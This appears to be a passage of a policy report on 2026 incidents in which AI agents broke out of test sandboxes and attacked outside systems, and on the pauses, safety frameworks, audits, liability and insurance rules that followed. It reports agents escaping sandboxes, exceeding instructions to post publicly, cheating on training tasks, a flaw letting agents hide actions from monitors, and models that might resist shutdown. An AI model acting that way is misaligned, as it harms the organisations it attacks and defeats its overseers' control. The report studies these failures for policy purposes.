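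OpenAI had to turn off the filters that refuse hacking requests, because the test would have measured nothing with them on. But it could still have used a monitor it already had, which only reads the agents' reasoning and wouldn't have spoiled the result. OpenAI's customers get filters, automated review and carefully written instructions, while its internal tests had none of these. The 2013 race model would predict this if developers first cut the precautions that buyers can't see, but an honest mistake would look the same from outside.

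Commercial aims may also have shaped the agents. Customers want persistence and teamwork from an agent that runs for hours, and OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex tasks. In training, some agents that couldn't finish a task in the intended way cheated and were rewarded for it, which made cheating more likely. The WebGPT paper had warned about this in 2021. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved properly. A developer in less of a hurry could check more tasks, although nobody has published figures on how many OpenAI checked.

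### Ordinary mistakes and unusual agents

Security experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments people had built. One spoke of "preventable security mistakes", as opposed to "autonomous rebellion". Most of those quoted work for security or technology companies, and the article describes a growing market in products for securing AI sandboxes, so they may have an interest in this diagnosis. It still fits Anthropic's cases very well, because somebody had left a connection open and no agent had to get past any safeguards to use it.

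Komaitis (2026), another sceptic of the "rogue AI" story, blames the internet itself rather than ordinary error. *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* argues that the internet can verify who is connecting but not whether an agent is acting within its authority. Komaitis opposes cutting agents off and would prefer to make the network more trustworthy. That would take years, and developers could still monitor their own tests in the meantime.

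Fabio Goncalves De Oliviera of Henley Business School is more suspicious of the companies' motives for disclosure. Goncalves De Oliviera argues in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?* that publicising faults found in testing lets developers present themselves as responsible and may encourage regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. OpenAI did call the attack a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI can't have expected to keep it quiet for long. Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose, because two of its victims hadn't noticed anything.

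Dillingham also argues, without relying on anyone's motives, that a capable agent will tend to seek more access whatever its task, because access helps with almost any goal. OpenAI tried to keep the agents off the internet, the simplest safeguard available, and failed. IST notes that, in OpenAI's account, earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. A barrier's success against earlier models is therefore weak evidence that it will stop a more capable one. IST also describes an OpenAI model that had no hacking task. It was told to report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox to post them publicly.

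Some precautions still work on more capable agents. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use, and the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the event, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attacks when tens of thousands of agents are running. But the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that several imperfect controls together can give protection that a single barrier can't. People also decide whether to use filters and monitoring, however capable the agents are. IST found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases all involved disabled filters, a path to the internet and no real-time monitoring.

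The intrusions are also relevant to Carlsmith's fear that a dangerous system will look safe in tests. Anthropic admits that its audits of Mythos 5 before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it discovered the problem only when it went back through its records. The agents were trying to finish a test, and no one has shown that they sought lasting power.

An ordinary mistake is enough to explain how the models got online in Anthropic's breaches. In OpenAI's, a mistake explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not how they got out, which took unusual ability. The published evidence doesn't show whether commercial haste contributed to either company's lapses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents,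 and that it expects these investigations could take weeks or months. To find out whether haste played a part, an investigator would need records that METR didn't see, above all what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another between the alert on 27 June and the restart on 7 July.

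## Voluntary restraint among competing developers

A developer that promises to take precautions has to decide whether the promise still applies if a competitor takes none. OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed this in writing before the intrusions of 2026, and both allowed themselves to take fewer precautions in that case. After the intrusions, both still paused some of their work, for between eleven days and several weeks.

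### Promises with an exception for rivals

The companies set out these promises in their *safety frameworks*, published policies that state which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a revision, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the competitor.

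This makes some sense, because if criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing them, and its filters still annoy honest customers. But every developer can reason the same way. Suppose that, on an invented 10-point scale, three companies have safeguards worth 8 and a fourth releases a dangerous system with safeguards worth 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other three could all drop to 5, almost the level of the least careful company. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met. The clause may not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

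Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new version relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and nobody is safer.

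The new condition will seldom be met. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a long lead is also under the least pressure to cut corners, so the promise is weakest in a close race, when people outside the company need it most. Still, Anthropic evidently hadn't given up on costly promises altogether. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline over the Pentagon contract, and Anthropic kept its two limits in that dispute at great expense.

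### What the companies stopped

Transformer's headline was premature. Within six months both companies had paused some training, though neither policy seems to have forced them to.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
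| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests, and training in its riskier environments | Several weeks for the training |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |

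The first two pauses, by OpenAI and Anthropic, followed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own breaches. Anthropic's pause covered unreleased models, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that ends a task when an agent seems to be trying to escape its test environment. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

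Both companies described these training pauses after the fact, so outsiders had no chance to check them. Even the dates are uncertain. Boston 25 News, carrying an Associated Press report, puts OpenAI's first halt in July. The pauses didn't stop the companies from selling AI. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

OpenAI's September pause was wider. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which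 let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that customers' use had never stopped.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had investigated the Hugging Face attack, published findings from a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

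Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because it affected a product customers were about to get. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a company to hold back an agent that oversteps its instructions, since business customers don't want one. The decision is less informative about Carlsmith's worry, which is about a system that passes its tests.

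### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's latest step differs from the others because no accident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. According to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), the delay doesn't affect models already on sale.

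Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Many come from the teams that make models more capable. This is better evidence of restraint than a delay alone, because a company could postpone one training run and use the time to prepare a bigger one. Anthropic says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

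Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check the results.

Two weeks is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require for models much more capable than their predecessors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. If, hypothetically, a developer produced such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait about two thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait nearly all the time.

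### What six weeks costs

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are close together and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest American rival were three months behind, and about a sixth of its lead over a Chinese company nine months behind. If Anthropic and that American rival both waited six weeks, the gap between them would stay the same, which is the main commercial argument for restraint by agreement.

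The delay looks smaller when measured against Anthropic's own pace. WPXI reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, it would advance about 77% further than in a full year at the old speed. Its progress won't stop entirely, because only one stage of work on one model has stopped.

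Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. Nobody can tell from one day's trading whether buyers liked the delay, thought it trivial or were reacting to something else. But the rise gives chief executives who fear that any delay would sink their share price one counterexample.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the August pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. So far, each company has decided what its pause covered and when it ended.

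### Calls to slow down together

After the summer's intrusions, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Because the letter was a request, it placed no obligations on the companies that a defector could break.

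Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that worry him now. He writes that studying them would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. Today's models do deceive and break into systems, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with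 a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He gives no calculation for this forecast.

Other company leaders quickly agreed, but to different things. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Under Musk's version, a company could keep the pledge and still build more capable agents internally. A rule that covered only releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model behind most of it was never going to be released.

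In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for legislation because he doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. He still rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei also explains how one company's caution might spread without any agreement. When someone joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is a fair example of it. It works for practices that recruits can see and care about, but less well for precautions that nobody outside the company can observe. Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence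 over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

### What OpenAI would measure

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's second essay. The proposal argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it, and thinks every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

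To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If *p* is the probability a model gave to each word that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, even though they would help competitors judge its progress.

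A developer could keep to an agreed perplexity limit and still make its model more capable in other ways. Diario TI reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between developers. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

Diario TI, citing The Next Web, adds that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The essay relies on agreement between developers and gives governments no specific role. A company that secretly broke such an agreement would gain the most from it, since its rivals would be holding back. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards.

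### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by watching training as it happens, checking whether a company keeps its promises, and reporting incidents. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By contrast, researchers from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI in the summer, after the attack. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said that outsiders were relying on developers to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, and that recent incidents showed developers "doing neither" (WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

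Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, but critics ask how independent they can be. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an embedded evaluator. The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but Open Philanthropy provides part of its funding. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

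These ties are a good reason for companies not to choose their own evaluators. So far, though, METR has acted independently. It published its estimate that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, even though this was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. Accenture has $200 million a year to lose if Anthropic dislikes what it reports, much more than METR does.

Evaluators can publicly report that a company has broken a promise, but reporting it doesn't by itself make the company stop. Their access would still reduce what a company could gain by breaking an agreement. A company that trained in secret during an agreed pause might gain months on its rivals, but evaluators on site would probably catch it within days, and the rivals could then resume training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is likewise easier to sustain when firms can't hide their progress.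 But this approach requires evaluators at every leading company, including any in China.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

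The reported commitments concern how each company supervises itself, and a signatory could meet them while training as fast as it liked. A company that broke them would save the cost of the controls but risk embarrassment and perhaps President Trump's anger. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests that his anger could be expensive. But Trump opposes slowing AI down, so a company has little reason to expect that going too fast would anger him.

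### Safety agreement or cartel

Competitors who agree to slow down may also violate US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agreed not to train a larger model before June, they would keep a better product from their customers, much as a cartel does when it limits output. A safety motive may not be a valid defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

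Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Shared safety tests are easier to defend legally because companies that pass can still compete on speed and price. A company can also delay its own training without anyone else's agreement, as Anthropic did in November. The legal risk is greatest when developers agree to limit capability without government involvement. OpenAI's proposal is the closest to such an agreement. A law that imposed the same limit on all developers would avoid the problem because they wouldn't need an agreement.

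A slowdown might benefit whichever developer is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's claim that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would put new companies out of business because they can't afford to comply. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state-run Global Times similarly described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

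The charge is convincing where compliance costs about the same for every company. Accenture's contract costs Anthropic $100 million every six months, about 0.6% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. A start-up with revenue of $50 million in that time couldn't pay it. Amodei answers that the rules should apply only to companies at the frontier. Some of his proposals would also mainly affect the leading companies. For example, a wait that begins when a model "advances the frontier" doesn't delay companies that are behind, and gives them two more weeks to catch up.

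Both sides may be right about motives and still disagree about the policy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back purely to protect their own profits and still reduce the danger to everyone. A slowdown that keeps today's leaders ahead could also reduce the danger, while leaving customers with higher prices and fewer suppliers. Whether the added safety justifies those harms depends on how large the danger is, which can't be judged from the companies' profits.

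### Shareholders and spending commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic made these promises while preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its offering until 2027, citing safety concerns. The delay postpones when the company has to answer to public shareholders every quarter. Safety may not have been the only reason. More than 15 states were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to WYSO, and it was a poor time to sell shares.

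On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies must give investors before a public sale of shares, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also says that models might resist being shut down, and that new ones might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

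Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. The filing's statements about rivals are more useful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will take on embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model without its rivals doing the same, which was somewhat more than he had expected. But it still tells investors that it needs recursive self-improvement, which its 14-day wait is supposed to slow.

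Anthropic has the money for a short delay. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from an accounting rule, because notes that investors could exchange for shares rose in value along with the company. Its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion, and thezvi puts its cash on hand at $131 billion before the share sale.

Anthropic's future bills are a stronger reason to hurry. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reported more than $500 billion in spending commitments, and thezvi puts the computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. They include up to $120.5 billion for computers supplied by SpaceXAI, Musk's company and the maker of the rival model Grok. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are running, which Anthropic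 expected in December. Six weeks at that price comes to about $4.3 billion, which Anthropic would owe a competitor whether or not it trains a new model. It can use the machines to serve customers or do safety research during a delay, but a year's delay would be much harder to explain to shareholders.

### Who could order a longer pause

Both companies have unusual structures meant to let someone put safety before profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns but doesn't specify how. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, helps choose its directors. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special Class F share and can overrule the trust together with employees, and the trust takes over only once enough founders have left.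 He thinks the trust looks good for corporate governance but not designed for AI safety.

If he is right, Anthropic's restraint depends mostly on its founders. Impatient investors couldn't vote them out for delaying a model, but nobody inside the company could easily stop them if they made the mistake Carlsmith describes and underestimated the danger.

OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. On paper, this is a stronger power than Anthropic's trust has. But the foundation received about a quarter of the company, so a long pause would reduce its own wealth and the money it has for charity. The companies' executives announced the training pauses of 2026 themselves, and neither the foundation nor the trust has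 publicly had to impose one against their wishes.

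## Laws that put the cost back on developers

After the July attack, the head of Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which OpenAI had no obligation to provide. Legislators could require developers to pay for the harm their systems cause, buy insurance against it, pass checks before a release, or pay a tax. These measures affect the decision to release a system at different points and fail in different ways.

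### One release under four laws

In the example based on Carlsmith's argument, a company gains $100 million if its system is safe and loses $1 billion if it isn't, so it releases the system whenever it estimates the risk of failure at less than about 9%. Suppose a failure would also do $3 billion of damage to outsiders, which the company doesn't count when it decides.

If the law makes the company liable for that damage, its possible loss rises to $4 billion and its threshold falls to about 2.4%. A board that estimates the risk at 5% would then hold back. But a board that estimates it at 2% would go ahead even if the true risk were 20%. Liability leaves the estimate to the board, and a court acts only after someone is hurt.

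Compulsory insurance adds a second estimate of the risk, made by the insurer. An insurer that must cover the $3 billion and puts the risk at 5% has to charge at least $150 million, which is more than the product can earn. The developer then cancels the release, even if its board thinks the risk is small. If the insurer also underestimates the risk, it charges a low premium and the release goes ahead.

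A required test or audit can stop a release no matter how profitable the release would be. But this works only if the test catches dangerous systems, and Carlsmith's main fear is a dangerous system that passes.

A tax of $20 million on every release lowers the threshold only to about 7.3%, so the board that estimates 5% still pays the tax and releases the system. A government could tax dangerous systems more heavily, but it would have to know which ones were dangerous.

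### Strict liability and damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary negligence law is too weak, because courts tend to ask whether a company skipped a known precaution and rarely consider whether it should have released the product at all or done more research to find better precautions. He proposes that courts treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability, which would make developers liable for the harm they cause even if they had taken reasonable care.

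Even under strict liability, a court can't collect more than a company owns. Weil proposes charging punitive damages (money beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident shows that a system could have caused a disaster. These damages would replace the part of the compensation for a disaster that no court could collect.

For example, the release in the comparison with pollution had a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm, and the developer had only $500 billion. It could not pay for the other $4.5 trillion, which has an expected value of $45 billion. If the same system also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, damages of $450 billion for the near miss would add the missing $45 billion to the developer's expected liability. If the chance of a near miss is only 5%, the damages would have to be $900 billion, which the developer doesn't have. In this example, near misses have to be at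 least nine times as likely as the disaster for the damages to cover the full $45 billion.

US constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's own damages would be lawful. Weil's approach would call for punitive damages of 4,500 times the harm for a near miss that did $100 million of damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, but Weil's damages are mainly for the danger to such people. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of ten or more.

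Critics of strict liability object that it can keep a worthwhile product off the market because it ignores the benefits to users. Courts also usually reserve the rule for uncommon activities that are dangerous even when everyone takes care. By 2026, using a chatbot was about as common as driving, but training a frontier model was much less common.

Damages of any size also deter little if victims don't sue, and some victims of the 2026 intrusions hadn't even noticed them.

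Congress has considered bills that would expand AI developers' liability and bills that would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish details of how the systems work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules that month.

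The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes companies liable for defective products without proof of fault. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover property used only for work. A family whose photographs an agent destroyed might win compensation under it, but a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

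### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

The *Financial Times* reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025) that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

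That distinction matters because many businesses run their agents on the same few models. Fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can use the premiums from a thousand houses to rebuild three. If a fault in one popular model made every customer's agent leak data on the same day, the insurer would face all its claims at once.

Specialist insurers now sell cover for AI agents. One start-up, AIUC, checks an agent against the company's own standard before offering cover. Such a policy gives the buyer of an agent a reason to restrict its permissions and keep records. Insurance is useful for losses from mistaken refunds and leaked files, but much less useful for a disaster larger than the whole insurance industry could pay for.

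The United States faced the same difficulty with nuclear power. No insurer in the 1950s would cover a severe reactor accident in full, and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has renewed it several times. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together these come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

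Sharing the bill for accidents gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety, a reason AI developers mostly lack. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for which insurers paid out about $71 million, nuclear plant operators set up a body through which they inspect one another's plants. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had to pay for one another's accidents, each would want to know what was happening in the others' test environments.

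But under the cap, a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond $16 billion, and a pool of that size would cover only about 0.3% of the $5 trillion harm in the example. A nuclear accident damages the region around a known plant, whereas harm from copies of a model could appear anywhere and be hard to trace. Congress adopted the cap partly to get the nuclear industry started. AI developers haven't needed such help to build their systems, so a cap would only benefit the developers unless it came with duties they would otherwise avoid.

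### What Illinois will audit

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also hire an outside auditor every year.

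The auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the law, for instance whether it wrote a framework covering each required topic, followed it and told the truth about it. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. Nobody has to certify that the model is safe. The company sets its own danger thresholds and the matching precautions, and because it can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to promise little.

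The audit rules address the worry about paid evaluators. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though perhaps only on the company's premises and without taking notes. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract for other work would disqualify an auditor.

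The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers autonomous action by models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that they evade oversight. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These duties would cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

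The law does much less to regulate access. No provision limits which websites, accounts or tools a model may reach, requires a sandbox, or requires a person to approve payments. The duties depend on who trained a model and how much computing power went into it. The programmer behind OpenClaw trained no frontier model, so the law would not apply to him, or to a clinic that gave an agent its patients' records. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and so excludes much of what the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about.

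Companies have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It isn't clear that the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. No one died, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had used deception to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. A law meant to catch warning signs would work better if it required companies to report any intrusion into another organisation's computers.

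The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, which gives victims no new right to sue. The publicity from a bad audit could easily hurt a listed company more than the fine.

### California, New York and the EU

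| Law | In effect | Outside check | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | None required | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
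| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the audit has no counterpart in California or New York law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification. Before the change, regulators relied mostly on what developers reported about themselves.

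Two California bills were intended to build a market for outside checks on AI. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would have been a strong incentive to get certified, but injured people would have recovered less money when a certifier had been too lenient, and certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require anyone to hire an auditor.

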